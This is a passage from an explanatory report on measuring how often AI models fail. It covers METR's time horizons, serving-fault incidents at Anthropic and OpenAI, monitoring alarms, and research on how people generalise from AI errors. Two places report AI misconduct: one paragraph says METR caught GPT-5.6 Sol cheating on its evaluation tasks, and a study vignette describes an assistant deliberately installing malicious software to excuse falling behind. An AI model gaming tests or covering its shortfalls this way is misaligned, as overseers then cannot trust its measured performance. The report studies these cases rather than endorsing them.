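The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and the method of analysis. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated the estimates for recent models, which lowered some by up to 20%.

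METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether cheating counted as failure. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any other public model it had tested. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

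METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Astra's figure presumably refers to 50% success. If so, and if a working week is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours assuming a constant hazard, or just under 8 hours using the ratio reported for Mythos.

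These horizons apply to tasks whose results are easy to check. In the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models also do worse on ordinary work than the horizons suggest. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. A company considering an agent for week-long projects would therefore do better to time a sample of its own projects and run the agent on those.

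### Long conversations

The length of a conversation is naturally measured in turns, each made up of a message and its reply. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), who used survival analysis to examine how many turns pass before a language model first contradicts itself under adversarial pressure. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the hazard of a first contradiction. The researchers also used accelerated failure time models, in which each circumstance hastens or delays failure, and these could give a warning before the first inconsistent answer. The failure times would not apply to ordinary customers, who seldom try to make the assistant fail.

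Survival analysis suits conversations because they end at different points. A customer who leaves satisfied after two turns provides no evidence about the third. Statisticians call such a record censored, and they count it only for the turns it lasted. For the billing assistant, with invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Turn | Conversations that reach it without a serious failure | First serious failures | Hazard | Survival |
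|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 10 | 2% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 92.2% |

Of the 1,000 conversations, 36 (3.6%) contain a serious failure in their first four turns. A conversation that lasts four turns has a higher estimated chance of a serious failure, 7.8%, because many of the 1,000 ended sooner and so had fewer turns in which one could occur.

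This estimate assumes that the customers who left were just as likely to meet a failure as those who stayed. But people with simple questions probably leave first. The disputes that reach turn 4 would then be harder than average, and the hazard would appear to rise even if the length of the conversation did not affect the assistant's performance. Mixed difficulty could have the opposite effect in METR's tasks, making a constant hazard seem to fall. The company can check for this problem by making a separate table for each kind of dispute. If the hazard still rises among disputes of similar difficulty, the length of the conversation is a more likely cause, and passing the customer to staff after the second turn might prevent some of the failures.

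## Failure by hour, week and version

Suppose the billing company judges a sample of conversations every week, and the share with a serious failure rises from 2% to 4%. The assistant may have got worse because the company released a new version, or because a fault developed in the serving system (the computers and software that run the model). Or the assistant may not have changed, and customers are bringing harder disputes or a new judge is marking more strictly. The company can't tell which of these happened from the failure rate alone, and each needs a different remedy.

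### Separating the causes

The company can test each explanation by holding everything else fixed.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed judge | The old and new judges' verdicts on the same conversations | Stored conversations and the judge's version |
| Shift in use | Both weeks' failure rates, recalculated with the same mix of demands | The kind of each demand |
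| New version | The old and new versions' answers to the same questions | A dated log of every change to the model, prompts, tools and documents |
| Fault in the serving system | Failure rates on different servers running the same version | The server that handled each request |

The company already has the conversations, so it can easily check the judge and the mix of requests, but it can check the servers only if it recorded which one handled each request.

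In October 2025, OpenAI investigated users' complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had deteriorated. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports several small problems but no single large one. Engineers ran the same tests on successive releases of the program and on two months of prompt changes, and found no decline. When they tested each type of hardware, results were slightly worse on some older machines, which the engineers removed. They also found a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence.

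People were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and more sessions ran so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. Performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware behind it. The investigation may still have missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a developer who writes as johnzfitch says that one released on 1 October remained after the investigation and that he reported its cause in January 2026.

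### Whether ChatGPT got worse in 2023

An early public dispute about a changing AI system was over what "worse" meant. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in July 2023, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged the model.

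Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tested composite numbers, they found that the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite. A program that always answers "composite" scores 0% on a test made up of primes and 50% on an even mix. Chen and his colleagues later used an even mix, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. That suggests some real decline on their prompt, though a much smaller one than the original figures implied. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

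They also found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as given fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had mostly added formatting marks around its code, and that the test didn't check whether the code was correct. The marks make an answer easier to read on a web page, but they break software that runs the answer directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this result did not show a loss of capability. But software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would still have failed much more often in June. A company could have fixed that with a line of code to strip the marks, whereas a real loss of programming skill would have required a different model.

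### Faults in the serving system

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three overlapping faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

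A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made models produce out-of-place words, such as Thai or Chinese words in a reply to an English question. The third appeared when new code exposed a bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word, depending on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

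About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The rate per request could still be low. At 0.8%, a person who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misdirected. The requests weren't independent, though, because follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were far less likely to be affected. Anthropic did not publish the share of misdirected requests that ended in a failure, so none of these figures is a failure rate.

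Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. According to the post-mortem, this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. By late August there were enough reports to prompt an investigation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers.

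Anthropic has since said it will run quality checks continuously on the live service. It also published a dated record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), on its status page. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the dates and notes that an earlier fault affected two other Claude models for 56.5 hours. Customers can use such dates to check whether their own failures began and ended with the fault.

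### The same model in a changed product

In spring 2026 Claude Code's users complained again, and some cancelled their subscriptions, as Fortune (2026) reported. This time the cause lay in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, describes three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce long waits | 4 March | 7 April |
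| Deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

The second change was meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made the program keep deleting it at every turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce.

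The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction immediately.

None of these changes affected Claude's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Someone who monitored Claude only through the API would have seen no decline, even though people using Claude Code had good reason to complain. The model was called Opus 4.6 throughout, so recording its name would not have shown the changes either. An assessor has to record the whole version, including the default settings and the instructions that users never see.

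Accuracy can differ between a model's API and its chat page even when nothing has gone wrong. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers could not be certain that both routes led to exactly the same model, but customers choosing a chat product can't be certain of that either.

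### Whether performance follows the clock

Many users suspect that chatbots get worse at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested this by giving GPT-4o one physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the dated model snapshot, settings and prompt the same, and collected 6,930 answers. The problem listed four statements about batteries and light bulbs, one of which was true. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly, so scores ran from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.632.

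The researchers averaged each set of ten answers and found no long-term drift. They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each wave accounts for. Six waves were statistically significant, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours, and together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the averages. Their sum swung by 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. A swing that large occurs when the waves reinforce each other, so the variation on most days would be smaller.

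No wave stood out at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends would instead produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. The observed 21-hour wave fits this explanation well. They attribute the difference between the expected 28 hours and the observed 30.9 hours to the limited resolution of their method.

The rhythm may be weaker than 20.3% suggests, or may not exist. The researchers tested about 88 wave lengths and allowed a 5% chance of a false positive at each, so about four would pass by luck. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time. A rhythm could also explain little of the overall variation. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of about 0.260²/10, or 0.0068, even if performance never changed. The published figures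 imply an actual variance of about 0.0069.

The study also covered only one task and one model, which was already more than a year old. Its scoring gave partial credit, so a swing of 0.139 in the score does not translate directly into a change in the failure rate.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to a compressed copy of the model, but they did not observe the servers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) found that demand for services hosting open models does vary by time of day, with the fewest requests at about 6 to 8 a.m. and the most at 3 to 4 p.m. This pattern alone does not show that quality changes with demand. Anthropic states in its 2025 post-mortem that it never reduces Claude's quality because of demand or the time of day, but that statement does not cover other companies' models.

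Nobody seems to have published an exact repetition of the experiment. The closest is a check by Wang and colleagues on about 50,000 answers from seven systems, collected between March and May 2026. The hour of the day explained at most 0.11% of the variation in whether an answer was correct, and the day of the week at most 0.04%. By comparison, the six waves in the GPT-4o data would explain about 2% of the variance of single answers, which is less than 20.3% because single answers vary much more than averages of ten. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against a large effect, but the test was imperfect. The models nearly always got many of the questions right, which left little room for variation, and the researchers did not check whether the daily pattern differed between weekdays and weekends.

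Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, ran GPT-4.1 agents on a particle physics problem over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but the quality of the results stayed roughly the same. With about 16 runs a day, the researchers could have missed a modest change in quality.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading tests evenly over at least one full week. This is sensible even if the rhythm they report turns out to be noise, because the mix of requests changes over the week and serving faults are intermittent.

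### Setting an alarm

An operator who judges a random sample every day can set an alarm for unusually high failure counts. Suppose the billing company audits 200 conversations a day, and 2% of conversations normally contain a serious failure. It will find an average of 4 failures a day. If failures are independent, the binomial formula gives a 0.25% chance of finding 11 or more in a day, so an alarm set at 11 would give a false alarm about once every 395 days. If the failure rate doubled to 4%, the daily chance of reaching 11 would rise to 18%, and the alarm would take an average of about five and a half days to sound.

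This alarm ignores everything that happened before today. Counts of 8, 7 and 9 on successive days would not set it off, although three such days in a row are suspicious. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. The company chooses a reference value between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 6, which is midway between 4 and 8. Each day it adds the number of failures to a running total, subtracts 6, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

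Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 6)

Here xₜ is the day's count and Sₜ is the running total. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 6. Starting from zero, counts of 5, 8, 7 and 9 give totals of 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the alarm sounds on the fourth day.

| Failure rate | Average wait, alarm at 11 in a day | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% (false alarm) | 395 days | about 420 days |
| Rises to 3% | 25 days | 12 days |
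| Rises to 4% | 5.6 days | 3.6 days |

The CUSUM gives slightly fewer false alarms and detects the smaller rise in half the time. Lowering the simple alarm from 11 to 10 would detect a doubling as quickly as the CUSUM, but it would give a false alarm about every 134 days. If the rate jumped to 8%, either alarm would usually sound on the first day.

These waiting times assume that failures are independent. If shared causes made the variance of the daily count twice its average, the simple alarm would sound falsely about every five weeks under the negative binomial, a standard model for such counts. The staff would soon learn to ignore it. The company should therefore set its limits from its own past counts, after removing days with known faults.

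Even a well-set alarm can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose the company's service had a routing fault like Anthropic's that affected 0.8% of conversations, and half of those failed. The overall failure rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.4%, and the simple alarm would take more than three months on average to sound. To find such a fault, the company would have to compare servers or test each one with the same questions. Auditing 200 conversations a day also wouldn't reveal a single very bad hour, because only about eight of the audits would fall in it.

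Another approach is to watch for changes in the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible next words or parts of words. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compare averages from repeated requests. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for the two older methods they tested.

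They estimated that cost using the prices of one OpenAI model, and the method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, the probabilities were available for 23% of the models they could reach. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this restriction by looking for prompts where even a tiny change in the model noticeably alters its answers. Neither method shows whether a change made the model better or worse, but an operator can use them to decide when to test again.

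### When old evidence expires

Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change and retesting whatever it affects, because tests of an old version may not apply to a new one. How much the operator has to redo depends on what changed. If the judge changes, the new judge can re-mark the stored conversations. If usage shifts, the operator can reweight the old results, as long as they cover the new demands. If the model changes, the operator has to collect new answers from it.

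The effects of a small change to a language model's instructions are harder to predict. If the billing company corrects one late fee in its price list, it might reasonably retest only questions about late fees. But Anthropic's instruction to write shorter messages, which looked like a matter of style, made Claude Code worse at programming. After changing the prompt, an operator should retest a sample of every kind of task.

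Customers may not know when a model service has changed. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months, and at six of the providers they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per service per year. If changes happen at random times, the chance that a service is unchanged six months after a test is about 67% at the lower rate and 33% at the higher one. Many of these changes may have been harmless, but a customer would have to run the tests again to find out.

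Frequent changes also limit how low a failure rate the company can show for any one version. At 200 audits a day, it would need 150 days to collect the 30,000 failure-free conversations that support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. The three changes to Claude Code and their reversals produced six new versions in 47 days. Even at 2,000 audits a day, the test would take 15 days, and only one of those versions is known to have lasted that long.

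## Why single failures weigh so heavily in judgement

Customers rarely see an operator's failure counts. They judge an assistant by a handful of their own conversations and by other people's stories, so a single bad answer can decide whether they use it again. Psychologists have studied how people generalise from single cases since the 1970s. More recent experiments test whether people generalise differently when the case involves an algorithm, such as an AI system.

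### Stories and statistics

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and said whether it contained more men or women. Of 99 people, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. This shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easy to remember. But a reader who remembers the library assistant's one absurd answer and none of its forty dull, correct ones will overestimate its failure rate.

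People may generalise from a case even when they know it is unusual. In a 1980 study by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett, people read a story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, the researchers told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare and others that she was atypical. The story worsened readers' opinion of people on welfare in general, even among those told she was atypical. A second experiment, which used a filmed interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal, had a similar result. People may therefore still judge an AI system by a single failure when the company correctly calls it "an isolated incident".

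In a 1982 review, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson found surprisingly little evidence that the vividness of a story explains such results. Colourful wording, photographs and film usually persuaded people no more than plain presentation did. Case histories tended to outweigh statistics, but Taylor and Thompson pointed out that this might be because people underuse statistics, in which case a dull story would be just as persuasive.

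Statistics sometimes win. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined the results of 61 papers that compared the two kinds of evidence. Stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or they themselves were at risk. Freling and colleagues found the reverse when the threat was mild, the issue had nothing to do with health, or it affected other people. A report of dangerous medical advice could meet all three conditions for a reader who asks the same chatbot about her own symptoms. A wrong closing time at the library meets none of them, so a published failure rate has a better chance of reassuring the library's readers. (These studies measured persuasion. They don't show that whichever evidence persuaded people led them to the right answer.)

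Stories also influence professional decisions. In *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win*, Giberson describes research on accounting decisions in which anecdotes swayed people even when they had directly relevant statistics. Encouraging a more scientific outlook and asking people to think of counterarguments each reduced the effect somewhat.

### After an algorithm makes a mistake

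In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw its errors. Participants then chose to stake a bonus on either the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

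Longoni, Cian and Kyung review later research in *Algorithmic Transference*. Prahl and Van Swol found in 2017 that bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a human adviser. Berger and colleagues (2021) found an exception when the algorithm could learn from its mistakes. Before seeing any mistakes, people in these studies often had no preference between the two advisers, and people in other studies preferred algorithms for numerical estimates. People can also blame an algorithm less than they would a person. In one study of brand scandals, the public was more forgiving when an algorithm had caused the harm.

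These experiments mostly concerned simple forecasts or recommendations. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Under the rules, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the examples, and who cared only about average winnings, would bid $0.50 times that success rate.

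| Failures in ten examples | Average bid | Success rate × $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Between one failure and five, the value of the chance fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. This may be partly because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their own skill. If they thought this would reduce the chance of success to 60% of what they had seen, sensible bids would still have fallen by 12 cents, from 27 to 21 to 15. Participants also saw only ten examples, few enough that a sensible person would keep some of their earlier opinion of AI.

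Participants reacted mildly to additional failures. The experiment cannot show how they reacted to a first failure, because every group saw at least one. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so it doesn't test whether people hold algorithms to a stricter standard than human advisers.

### From one system to another

A failure can also damage the reputation of systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had been cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

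| What participants read | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Care hours cut in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong unemployment benefits in Michigan, with the usual error rate | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| A similar Michigan case, in a later experiment | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same case, with a note that states' algorithms, or staff, differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The gap appeared in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology. In the experiments on this question, it ranged from about 0.34 to 0.65 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, then 60% to 68% of the time, a random person who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than a random person who had read about a human.

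Longoni and colleagues think the cause is a belief that algorithms are all alike. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people, and the note about algorithms' differences removed the gap. The gap also vanished when a person would review the algorithm's output before making the final decision. How much participants knew about AI made no difference.

The belief affected what people said they would do. Those who read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for benefits in their own state if an algorithm would calculate them. Someone who didn't apply for that reason could go without money they needed because different software had made a mistake elsewhere.

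This result warrants caution for two reasons. Several of the stories reported that "most" of an algorithm's calculations were wrong, so participants were generalising from a failure rate above 50% rather than from one bad decision. The note that removed the gap also stated that the algorithms shared "very few similarities", which more or less told participants how to answer.

Four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again found that people generalised an AI's errors more widely than comparable human ones. The paper suggests a different cause, which is that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. This explanation fits the exception that Berger and colleagues found.

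In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one assistant's misconduct lowers people's moral opinion of others of its kind, and found a difference between AI and people in only one of two experiments. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who in some versions deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The chatbot's misconduct lowered participants' opinion of chatbot assistants in general, and the person's misconduct lowered their opinion of human assistants by a similar amount. In the second, 684 people read about an assistant that was either an AI or a person, and rated all AIs and all humans. Misconduct by the AI lowered their opinion of AIs, but misconduct by the person did not lower their opinion of humanity.

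That difference may be sensible. An adult has met thousands of people, so one more bad person barely changes their view of people in general. They may have used only two or three AI systems, so a single failure can tell them much more about AI.

AI systems do share failures. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes research on people whom every available commercial model misclassifies, so trying another model doesn't help them. A blog post, *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which models that failed chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A user who catches one chatbot in a mistake therefore has some reason to check whether another makes it too. There is less reason to suspect Kentucky's benefits software because another agency's failed. Longoni and colleagues note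 that government agencies hire different contractors or build their own systems, so the systems are unlikely to be closely similar.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

Some mistakes seem worse than others because almost anyone could have avoided them. A person who fails at simple addition probably can't do algebra, but a language model that fails at it might still manage algebra. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use the term "human projection" for people's assumption that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI.

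ChatGPT 3.5, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people. It did no better on the problems that people found easy than on the ones they found hard. Participants in the study gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and about a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

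About 800 participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their estimate for a different, hard one. In the published regressions, a failure lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more if people found the failed problem easy rather than hard, and a success raised them by about 13 points more if people found the solved problem hard rather than easy. For participants who judged another person instead of ChatGPT, the figures were 11 and 16 points. People therefore applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT as to a person, but less strongly.

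Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real but unhelpful answers. Some parents saw answers on the right subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others saw answers that were equally useless but odder, such as advice about baby food in reply to the same question. Of the parents who saw the odder mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use Dewey (roughly 6 and 15 people), so the evidence about actual use is limited.

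Mistakes on easy items can also seem worse simply because more people notice them. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people to check labels that classified sentences as describing either jackets or laptops. Three groups of 45 saw 30 labelled sentences with eight mistakes, an accuracy of 73%. In one group the mistakes were on easy sentences, such as one that mentions a hood. In another they were on difficult sentences, and in the third they were on sentences that nobody could classify with confidence, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

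| Sentences with the mistakes | Labels that participants accepted | Participants' estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible | 86% | 78% |

Participants who saw easy mistakes gave the lowest estimate of accuracy. But their estimate was close to the share of labels they had accepted, so they may just have counted the mistakes they saw. The other participants missed many mistakes, partly because they tended to accept a label when in doubt. Papenmeier and colleagues did not say whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so their results may apply as much to judging people as to judging AI.

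The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against a special penalty for easy mistakes. Half of the participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and bid $0.23 on average, while the other half saw it fail on the most complex and bid $0.25. If the kind of mistake made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about one time in six. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about five cents, so a large effect is unlikely, but an effect of a cent or two remains possible.

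In the same experiment, participants' general expectations of AI did fall further after easy mistakes than after hard ones. Participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

The experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because their participants saw different evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one result and had to guess what it meant for a different problem. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten results in order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end, so they could easily learn where the tool was weak. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange mistakes as long as the pattern is clear. They propose testing this with failures that have no visible pattern, which often seems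 to be the case with real chatbots.

### When successes mislead

In Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment, successes on hard problems had the larger effect. Raux told Zaino in *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people overreact to successes on hard problems as well as to mistakes on easy ones. A manager who watches an AI system solve a difficult problem may wrongly conclude that it can be trusted with routine ones.

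Dreyfuss and Raux tested how this affects decisions. Participants chose 60 times whether a person or an AI should attempt a problem, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should attempt ten more problems of each kind.

The best choice was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving every problem to the AI would produce 13.2, and giving every problem to people 10.1. When the researchers gave the AI a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34% of participants gave it every problem and 55% made the best choice. When they presented it as a "black box", 15% gave it every problem and 73% made the best choice.

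These two groups had only 59 and 58 members. An earlier sample of 309 people also handed everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of them had misjudged which problems people found hard.

Other studies have found similar overconfidence. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing contrary evidence. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to humans' choices than to the model's. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a student who lets an AI correct an essay's grammar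 and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city.

People may also overestimate their own work when an AI has helped with it. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, researchers gave about 500 people logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and let half of them use AI. People who overestimate their results have less reason to check them, so they are more likely to miss the AI's failures. So the same person can judge an AI too harshly for a mistake they notice while trusting the rest of its output too much.

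### When one failure is good evidence

Giving a failure more weight than a success is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that the library's assistant is either good, failing on 1% of questions, or bad, failing on 20%. A new reader thinks there is a chance b that it is bad, asks one ordinary question and gets a wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is bad is now

0.20·b / (0.20·b + 0.01·(1 − b))

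| Chance that it is bad, before the question | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 45% |
| 5% | 51% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.08% |

A bad assistant is 20 times as likely as a good one to get the question wrong, but a good one is only about 1.2 times as likely as a bad one to get it right. It therefore takes about 14 right answers to offset the evidence from one wrong answer. So a newcomer who is almost persuaded by a string of successes and then put off by one failure may be reasoning well.

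A single failure changes the estimate less for a reader who has a long record of the system's answers. If the reader knows that 10 of the last 1,000 answers were wrong, another failure raises the estimated rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%. The calculation assumes the reader met the failure in ordinary use. A failure that someone picked out of thousands to show others is weaker evidence.

By this standard, some participants in the forecasting experiments clearly made an error, because they had watched the model beat a person and then bet their bonus on the person. Hamill's readers also ignored relevant information, unless they doubted what the researchers had told them.

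Dreyfuss and Raux's participants are harder to fault, at least at first. For someone who knows little about an AI system, what people find hard is a reasonable guide to what the system will find hard. This guide works fairly well for the agents that METR tests, which succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Relying on it stopped being reasonable in the delegation experiment, where participants could see, over the course of 60 problems, that the AI did about equally well on those people find easy and those they find hard.

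Whether a system can learn from a mistake also matters. A clerk who gives a wrong closing time will probably remember the correction, but an AI assistant may keep giving the same wrong answer until its operator changes something. METR's agents usually got the same result when they repeated a task, so a user who expects the same request to fail again will often be right, but would need more evidence to expect unrelated requests to fail.

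People can also reason soundly and still misjudge how often a system fails. *Beware of samples!* argues that many apparent errors of judgement come from skewed samples, and that people can't recognise and correct the skew. A user's memories of a month with a chatbot are a skewed sample, because strange failures are easier to recall than ordinary successes. Writing down every answer for a week would give a better estimate than memory, although the user would still have to check which answers were right.

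## Weighing a reported failure

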